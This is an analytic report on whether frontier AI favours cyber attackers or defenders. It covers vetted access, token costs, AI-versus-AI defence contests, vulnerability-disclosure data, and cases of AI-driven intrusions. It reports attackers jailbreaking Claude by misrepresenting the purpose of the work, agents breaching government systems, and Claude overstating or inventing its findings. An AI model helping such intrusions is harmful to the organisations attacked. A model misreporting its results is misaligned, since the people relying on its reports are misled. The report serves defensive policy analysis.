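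Defenders can give a model the source code, a map of the network, the settings of each machine and the logs of past incidents. An attacker has to work these out from outside, and each probe may set off an alarm. The advantage mostly disappears with open-source software, where both sides can read the same code. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, in code that anyone could have downloaded. AI also weakens the advantage for closed software by making reverse engineering easier. Outsiders will find it hardest to learn how a particular organisation has set up its systems.

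Defenders also have legal permission to test at length. An intruder may get only one try, but a defender can run a model 50 times on a copy of the network and then close any route it finds. If the model succeeds once in ten tries, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But attackers can practise privately on any software they can install themselves, so defenders have this advantage only on systems attackers can't copy, such as live networks, online services and programs written in-house.

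The right to change the system probably helps defenders more than either of these. A defender who fixes a flaw stops every later attacker from using it, including those with better models. Defenders can also disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or filter suspicious traffic while waiting for a patch. However, most organisations run software they didn't write, and rely on its maker to fix it. When OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, they reported them to Google, which wrote the fix. A hospital with an old medical scanner likewise depends on its manufacturer.

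Vetted users also work with fewer interruptions. A jailbreaker may have to keep rewording requests, and loses the account if the developer notices. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete some tasks that his team had tried and failed to do with earlier models, on and off for weeks. He gave this endorsement for OpenAI's own announcement and credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals. Defenders don't have this advantage over someone using an open-weight model, because that person doesn't depend on an account the developer can close.

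### What more computing power buys

A model that works on a task for longer can try more ideas and recover from more mistakes. In results on The Last Ones published in March 2026, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and each further step took more tokens than the last. For example, if a model completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, it would need about a billion to reach 22.

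A better model can improve results more than a tenfold increase in tokens. With the limit fixed at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Defenders who can't get the best models can therefore close part of the gap, but probably not all of it, by running a weaker model for longer. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found that doubling the limit from 300 turns to 600 modestly narrowed GPT-5.6-Cyber's gap behind Sol.

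Developers pay for much of the computing that vetted defenders use. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources, and aimed to have them using the access within six months. A jailbreaker has to pay for tokens or steal an account, and risks having the heavy use investigated. Large, steady budgets therefore give defenders an advantage over jailbreakers, but a smaller one over a government running an open-weight model on its own computers.

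### Whom rising costs would favour

The need for computing power could also come to favor attackers. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that older automated security tools needed little computing power, while the most powerful AI capabilities need more and more. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, whereas an attacker only has to pay for enough to attack one part of it.

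At list price, 100 million input tokens cost $800 with Mythos 5.2, not counting output. An attacker could spend that amount to examine one of a company's programs, but the company would pay $800,000 to examine 1,000 programs as thoroughly, and would have to pay again as the programs changed or better models appeared.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which program has a usable flaw, though, and may have to search several. Let *D* be the defender's budget, spread evenly over *N* programs, and *A* the attacker's budget, spread over the *k* programs the attacker chooses to search. The attacker spends more on each of those programs when

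*A* ÷ *k* > *D* ÷ *N*

A defender with $1 million to search 1,000 programs can spend $1,000 on each. An attacker with only $50,000 can spend more on each program, $2,500, by searching just 20 of them.

Defenders can reverse this where they share software. If 10,000 companies use the same program and each contributes $100 to examining it, together they fund a $1 million examination, and one patch can protect them all. Glasswing works partly this way, since its partners maintain software that many other organisations use. Pooling doesn't help with in-house programs or a particular company's network configuration, so the CNAS argument is strongest there.

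Among attackers, states would gain most from rising costs because they have the money and may be willing to spend it on a single target. Criminals have to recover their costs from victims, so expensive attacks would price many of them out. Among defenders, large software companies could keep up on their most important products. Small organisations would fall furthest behind, unless someone else did the searching for them.

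Prices since 2025 have not clearly followed the pattern that worried CNAS. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, a fall of 68% in seven months. Successful attacks in AISI's recent tests cost about $42 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $50 in GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. At those prices, a criminal gang can afford as many attempts as a government. CNAS's concern could still apply to the hardest targets, where a model may have to run for much longer, but money is no longer much of a barrier to either side on ordinary networks.

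### Contests between the two sides

The best-known test of AI defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched real open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%) and patched 43 of those they found (80%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. The result no longer reflects what the best AI can do, but it showed that automated systems could repair flaws cheaply as well as find them.

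The contest gave defenders nearly ideal conditions, because they had the source code and nobody was attacking the software while they worked. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents defending machines that were under attack. They ran 23 matches between two teams of agents on a platform owned by Hack The Box. Each team had an identical vulnerable machine, one agent to defend it and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Defending agents had full control of their own machine, but attacking agents got only the other machine's network address.

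The result depended on what the researchers counted as a successful defence.

| Measure of success | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defence: patched at least one vulnerability | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defence: patched at least one and kept all services running | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defence: patched at least one, kept all services running and let no intruder in | 7 (15.2%) |

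Defence did significantly better than attack by the least strict measure, but the difference was not statistically significant by either of the stricter ones. More than half of the teams that patched something failed to keep all their services running. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were won by capturing the opponent's secret files, and the other eight were decided by which team kept its services running.

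The defending agents' trouble keeping services running supports another of CNAS's arguments, that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker who crashes a target by mistake can try another one, but a defender who crashes their own hospital's booking system causes some of the disruption they were supposed to prevent.

Balassone and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that AI inherently favours attackers, but 46 teams is a small sample for that conclusion. The gap between 28.3% for attack and 15.2% for the strictest defence is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the data fit anything from a slight edge for defence to a 30-point edge for attack. The attack and defence measures also aren't equivalent. An attacker succeeded by getting in at all, and only one team went on to take full control, while a defender could fix one flaw and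 leave others open.

Both contests also left out advantages that matter in practice. Fifteen minutes is too short for a defender to use patience or a large budget, and real defenders don't usually start on an unfamiliar machine with an attacker already trying to get in. But few real defenders have an agent that fully controls every machine and can change it immediately. Near-parity between copies of one 2025 model is a reason to doubt that either side wins automatically, but it doesn't show what happens when a jailbroken model attacks a network whose owners have a better model, or none.

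### The limits of vetted access

Most organisations are outside these programmes. OpenAI has approved two thousand organisations, but the United States alone has around 50,000 community water systems. OpenAI acknowledges that many organisations that run essential services have few security staff and old equipment, and says that access to a model is useful only with training and support. It is piloting both with an information-sharing centre for state and local governments.

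An organisation can benefit from frontier models without having its own account. OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into tools that defenders already use. Anthropic (2026) also offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Using such products makes sense for a small water company that will never employ anyone to write exploits, but someone there must still deal with the flaws, because a scan can only report them.

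Defenders outside the programmes have to use the public models, whose safeguards obstruct them. Anthropic describes its public safeguards as conservative and says they block most cyber work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models in August. Defenders can use open-weight models instead, as attackers do, but these give them no capability advantage over those attackers.

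A government or developer can also take access away. The June export order cut Glasswing partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks. When access returned, it at first covered only a group of US organisations, although Anthropic had just extended the project to more than fifteen countries. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from an attacker who has already downloaded it. Defenders who depend on vetted access would be wise to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

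Another concern is that developers choose which security companies get access to their models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Axios observed that this access had joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage. A firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down may lose customers to one that they accept, however good its staff are.

Outsiders can also gain access to models meant only for vetted users. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. Such a leak can be worse than a jailbreak, because the intruder gets a model that already has fewer safeguards, without the loss of performance that a jailbreak can cause. The risk grows with every organisation admitted. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at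 least one leak would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With 2,000 organisations, a leak would be practically certain.

Developers try to make leaked access less useful. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, so a stolen password is useless without the device. It also checks users' identities and monitors use. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Someone using a stolen account therefore risks detection, as a jailbreaker does. These measures are less effective against an authorised employee who misuses the model, because that person has the key and some of their requests may look like ordinary work.

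Giving more defenders access to the model leaves fewer without it, but creates more accounts that attackers could steal. Building the model into a security product partly avoids this tradeoff if customers can get its findings without being able to give it arbitrary instructions.

### Holding back the public release

Developers can also extend defenders' lead time by giving them a model before the public gets any version of it. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. After that, vetted users' lead over anyone with a Fable account depended entirely on the safeguards.

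On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he said the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it improved monitoring. In August, OpenAI had delayed Astra after finding critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

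The announcement also included a six-week delay. CyberScoop calls it a delay to the latest model's release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay to training. A release delay can give defenders lead time with a model that attackers lack. During a training delay, neither side has the model yet, so defenders get more time to use their existing tools but no new capability.

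To see what a release pause is worth, count in months from the day vetted defenders get a model. Let *d* be the wait until its public release, *j* the time from then until attackers jailbreak it, and *w* the time until they can get an equally capable model some other way. Then

lead time = min(*d* + *j*, *w*)

Suppose an open-weight equivalent will arrive after five months and attackers will need one month to find a jailbreak in the public version. Releasing the public version at once gives defenders a one-month head start, and waiting two months gives them three. Waiting six months gives them only five, because attackers can use the open-weight model from then on.

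*w* can be much shorter than five months, because it also covers jailbreaks of rival models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public a little over two weeks after Glasswing began. The model was not far behind Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges, and AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak of it within six hours. Few attackers are as good at jailbreaking as AISI, but one who was would have cut the two months gained by Anthropic's caution to about two weeks.

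The formula also assumes that vetted defenders have the model during the pause. Amodei's announcement concerned general release, so vetted defenders could still get access. If Anthropic holds a model back from them too, the pause gives its engineers time to improve the classifiers, and *j* may be longer when the model comes out, but defenders outside the company gain nothing from the model until then.

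Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's restraint can lead others to follow, and proposes legislation to set the pace for the whole industry. Other companies' decisions affect lead time at least as much as Anthropic's, because Anthropic can make *d* as long as it likes but cannot control *w*.

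## Vulnerability records: finding flaws and fixing them

Lead time is useful to defenders only if they fix flaws while it lasts. The public records of vetted access since April 2026 seem to give mixed evidence on whether they do. Large companies with access have published more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before and apparently patched them just as quickly. But open-source projects have yet to fix the flaws described in thousands of reports, and many organisations take months to install the patches they receive.

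### From discovery to installation

A search for vulnerabilities first produces candidates, such as a crash or a piece of code that looks unsafe. Someone then has to triage them, which means checking that each one is real, that an attacker could reach it and that nobody has already reported it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes the usual next steps. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor and often allows 90 days before making details public. The vendor writes and releases a patch, normally with a security notice and an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the international register of known flaws. For open-source software, the project's maintainers do this work, and many of them are volunteers. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

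The release also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and read the description of the problem in the notice. Mosk cites a 2012 study which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

A patch protects people who install it promptly but can endanger people who don't. Suppose attackers need three days to turn a patch into a working exploit, and a company takes 90 days to install it. The company is then exposed to that exploit for 87 days. If attackers were about to find the flaw anyway, the patch's release makes little difference to the company's safety, but if they would never have found it, the company is less safe than before.

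### The firms that got Mythos Preview

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, treated the launch of Project Glasswing as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control give one group something that another group lacks. He compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

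Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, uses the firms without access to estimate what would have happened to the others:

effect = (change at firms with access) − (change at firms without access)

He measured the changes in logarithms because the Glasswing firms already published far more vulnerabilities than the Chinese ones. The effect was 0.784, so disclosures rose to about 2.2 times their expected level (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Before the launch, a typical Glasswing firm published 29 vulnerabilities a month, so the increase was about 36 more a month.

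Many of these flaws were serious. High-impact vulnerabilities, those with above-median scores for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, without an account or any help from the victim, roughly doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

The timing also fits, since the two groups showed no significant divergence before March 2026, when launch partners were already using the model. Mosk found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

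Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed the firms' repairs of flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities. Similarly, Anthropic had said in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

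But these measures include only disclosed flaws. A firm that can't keep up may leave flaws unfixed and unpublished, and its average repair time will still look good. According to Anthropic, partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first month and had not yet disclosed most of them by then. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 may include finds by organisations outside the study, but it suggests that a large backlog of undisclosed flaws could exist without showing up in Mosk's data.

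### How much of the increase came from Mythos

The Chinese firms never had access, but they are not close matches for the Glasswing firms. The 27 that Mosk identified by name averaged five vulnerabilities a month each before the launch, while the Glasswing firms averaged 29. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's vulnerabilities. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days and limits what they may share abroad. These differences would distort the result only if their effect had changed around April 2026, and Mosk found no evidence of that. Adding Russian firms made no difference, because the nine in the sample published only ten vulnerabilities in the period.

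A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the value of vetted access, because Chinese firms couldn't use other leading US models either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Glasswing launch, and the Glasswing firms could buy it. The 120% increase may therefore combine the effect of Mythos with those of GPT-5.5 and later models.

Mosk's second comparison avoids most of this problem by using 26 large firms outside China that could buy the public models but did not have Mythos at the launch. Relative to these firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence is weaker. This comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June. The shorter period probably explains part of the gap between the two results, because in the comparison with Chinese firms, the estimates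 for the first two months were 27% and 68% above February's level, and most of the later ones were higher.

The credits for individual flaws also suggest that Mythos was not the only cause. The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published vulnerabilities a month before access and 32 afterwards. That eightfold rise is the best evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths if staff also found the flaws that firms published without crediting anyone. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of that rise came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other Glasswing members, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so many of the newcomers were presumably using public AI models.

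Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one vulnerability in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were no more likely to stop work altogether. Mosk concludes that they moved to software the model had not reached, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access.

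That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a small drop of about one vulnerability every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code. Part of that drop may continue an earlier decline. The drop is also relative, and flaws in the firms' code credited to people active in 2024 roughly doubled, so it may reflect other researchers' gains more than a fall in the specialists' own output.

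The number of disclosed flaws is an awkward measure of security. It rises when a firm finds more of its flaws, but also when it writes worse code or publishes flaws it would once have fixed quietly. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, either. Fixing 400 flaws makes a product much harder to attack if it had 500 to begin with, but may barely slow an attacker down if it had 10,000.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

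Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting at publication, fell by about 70%.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell because the total grew. The number exploited did not change relative to the large firms outside China. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 377 vulnerabilities a month (13 × 29), and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. With 36 more per firm, the total becomes 845. If attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls by more than half, to 0.8%, even though no attack has been prevented.

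Mosk makes the same point and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. More importantly, attackers apparently did not use the added flaws, although the firms had just published them. The data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but they rule out a doubling.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it hasn't yet. Mosk expects a delay, because attackers had already developed before the launch most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to detect in half a year.

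Relative to the large firms outside China, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers did not ignore the new flaws for lack of tools. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets. If so, the result may not last, because an attacker with a cheap, capable agent can work on many more flaws at once. The study mostly covers a period when few attackers had a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Its data end on 28 October, a week before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

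### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Most of the firms in Mosk's study have large, paid security teams. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports what it finds to the maintainers and records the reports in a public ledger. The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the ledger since it appeared, gives a harsh verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of 37,966 findings, the ledger marked just 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

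Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article came out, but its dashboard summarising the same programme (Anthropic, 2026) shows in more detail what happened to the findings.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
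| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair because the findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage. Maintainers had been told about only 5,087 of them and had patched 12% of those.

The number of fixes is also disputed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are part of Anthropic's 629. If so, maintainers had already patched about 412 of the flaws that VulnCheck treats as unfixed. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference on the dashboard, but a likely reason is that the ledger omits a flaw's details until the disclosure period ends, which can be some time after the patch.

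The ledger and the dashboard also show different trends. VulnCheck stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Over the same two months, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. In May, the dashboard listed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported, according to a copy of its text at Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. Maintainers have therefore patched 12% of reported flaws, up from 6% in May. But the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Many of those reports were only weeks old in November, so some patches were probably on the way.

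Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings after outside review. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

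Delay gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity's September review lists 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is evidence that this is happening. If others can find these flaws independently, some attackers probably can too. Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck misreads the ledger when it cites the 1,654 duplicates as evidence of independent discovery.

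### The work that reaches maintainers

Anthropic has tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by reporting 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws straight to maintainers, without an outside check. Since October, projects have also been able to sign up for a scanner that sends them unreviewed reports. Skipping review speeds up reporting but leaves the triage to maintainers.

The widely used data-transfer tool curl shows how much work that can be. The project received 45 reports from Anthropic and has published 34 of them. Its maintainers decided that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine. In late October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Cornelißen writes that the project attributed the change to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

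Curl rejected about three quarters of the reports it had assessed, while Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. These figures can both be accurate, because Anthropic's rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, for example because they think no attacker could reach them. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers, according to Garrity. Volunteers who believe Claude's rating will drop other work for flaws that could have waited.

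Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and gains attention from a strong headline. He runs a small scanning service himself, so he has an interest in the comparison he draws with it. His service checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This supports the case for careful triage, but Anthropic would need far more reviewers to do the same with tens of thousands of candidates. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already get more reports than they can handle.

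AI can report flaws and write patches for them, but maintainers still need to check the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested the vetted-access versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and better models have come out since. Still, a faulty patch that looks correct may be worse than no patch, because people stop looking for the flaw.

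### Installing the patches

Organisations that use software also have a queue of fixes to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026). It had fixed nearly 1,000 in September, about ten times the normal monthly number. In all of 2020, its previous record year, it fixed 1,261. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many.

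VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new CVE entries across all software in 2026 by 9 November. The French technology site Clubic reported later that month that the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At a steady share, doubling the total also doubles the number of exploited flaws, from under 700 to about 1,400. At the Glasswing firms, by contrast, the share fell and the number stayed about level. This suggests that other firms are doing worse, but it doesn't prove it, because the two figures use different time limits for counting a flaw as exploited.

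The people who install fixes also have little time. Mosk's data cover vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. For the few that attackers exploited, the data give the time from publication to the first public evidence of an attack.

| Makers of the software | Already under attack when published | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 57% | 0 |
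| Large firms outside China without early access | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 41% | 17 |

Evidence of an attack may appear long after the attack itself, so the real times are probably shorter. They may also have fallen since March, as models got better at writing exploits. The records don't yet show whether they have, because only five of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from the launch period first came under attack in the 90 days after disclosure, which is too few for an estimate.

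Organisations typically take about three months to patch a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. For software in the last row of the table, half of the exploited flaws were attacked within 17 days of publication. An organisation that takes three months to patch will often be open to attack for more than two months.

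Installing every patch at once is not safe, because patches can break other software. Krebs reports that Microsoft's huge releases are straining the corporate teams that have to test them. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. After such an outage, an organisation may well test its next patches for longer.

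Security teams can instead start with the flaws attackers are already exploiting. By mid-October 2026, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. That list is manageable, but this approach depends on attackers continuing to ignore nearly all other flaws. If AI lets them exploit far more, teams that patch only flaws already known to be exploited will fall behind.

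### How far the records conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between the records arises because they cover different groups. Mosk's study covers some of the world's richest technology companies up to the release of a patch, and does not track whether users install it. VulnCheck's figures cover reports to open-source projects and leave out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and fixes without Anthropic's help. A large firm can therefore benefit from Mythos while a volunteer project struggles with the same model's output.

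Mosk's own data offer weak evidence of this divide. Excluding Google lowers the estimated effect more than excluding any other member, and excluding the Linux Foundation, the launch partner that represents open-source software, raises it the most. Disclosures at the Linux Foundation therefore grew by less than average. This result comes from only one organisation, but it is consistent with the curl case.

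The records disagree about repair capacity. Mosk finds no slowdown in repairs, while Anthropic and VulnCheck describe long queues. Mosk's measures don't cover flaws still waiting for a patch, so the queue figures are better evidence on this point. Mosk himself thinks fixing may become the main constraint.

VulnCheck and Mosk also interpret low exploitation differently. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest were much use to them. Mosk sees similar figures as a sign that defenders are reaching flaws before attackers do. Low exploitation fits both explanations. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442, so even the difference between two and six could be chance.

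Stronger safeguards would help with some of these queues more than others. A jailbroken model as good as Mythos could find flaws that defenders have found but not yet patched, and there are thousands of those in open-source software alone. Keeping such a model from attackers gives maintainers time to patch them. It does much less for an organisation that has left a released patch uninstalled for three months, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and a free model may be good enough to help them exploit it.

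## Records of attacks that used AI

Attackers have got frontier models to help them break into real organisations despite the models' safeguards. Investigators find it harder to establish whether the attackers needed those models, because they rarely see the whole attack. A model's developer can read what users asked it to do but may never learn what happened to the victim. Security companies and government agencies can examine the victim's network, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used.

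### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

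The group jailbroke Claude by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. The attackers ran the model through Claude Code, connected to ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic did not say which version they used. Claude mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords or taking data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission.

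Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure doesn't measure how much Claude added to what the attackers could do. A skilled team could have run many of the same tools with its own scripts and more staff, and nobody knows how much less it would have achieved that way.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check all of its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

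Even so, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. The security company Irregular was more cautious in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. It thought that the model made a skilled team faster and more effective, but that people still chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. It also thought that models of the time were not robust enough to run a whole campaign alone.

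Outsiders also had little chance to check Anthropic's account, because the company named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to search their systems for the same attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later reported that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that a person had directed the final removal of data. All three writers work for Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation. The company had mixed motives in reporting the case, which made its safeguards look weak but also advertised what its model could do.

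GTG-1002 is still the best-documented case in which a jailbreak may have made a difference. Open-weight models lagged through most of 2025, and at the doubling rate AISI measured, that lag meant the best models with safeguards could handle tasks roughly 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open-weight models could. The open-weight models of September 2025 would therefore probably have been poor substitutes for an agent that worked for hours at a time. This advantage lasted less than a year, since by June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude models newer than any that GTG-1002 could have used.

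### The intrusion in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had spent four days breaking into the systems of an unnamed Asian government. Reuters reported that the *Financial Times* had identified the agencies as Taiwanese (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). A day after Dream's report, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had hit government agencies in July and said the agencies had dealt with the incident.

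The company Dream recovered the agents' working files, and SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes Dream's findings in detail. The agents attacked in 12 waves, with up to eight working in parallel on different targets. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

The ministry's account doesn't fit that headline, because it said the hackers had combined manual work with help from AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at the company Semgrep, likewise told Reuters that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective. The difference may come from the evidence each side had, since files left behind by the agents would record what the agents did but not what a person did by hand.

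Reports of the damage differ too. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the attackers moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter report only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities, which is much less serious. Dream declined to give Reuters the data that might have shown which report is correct.

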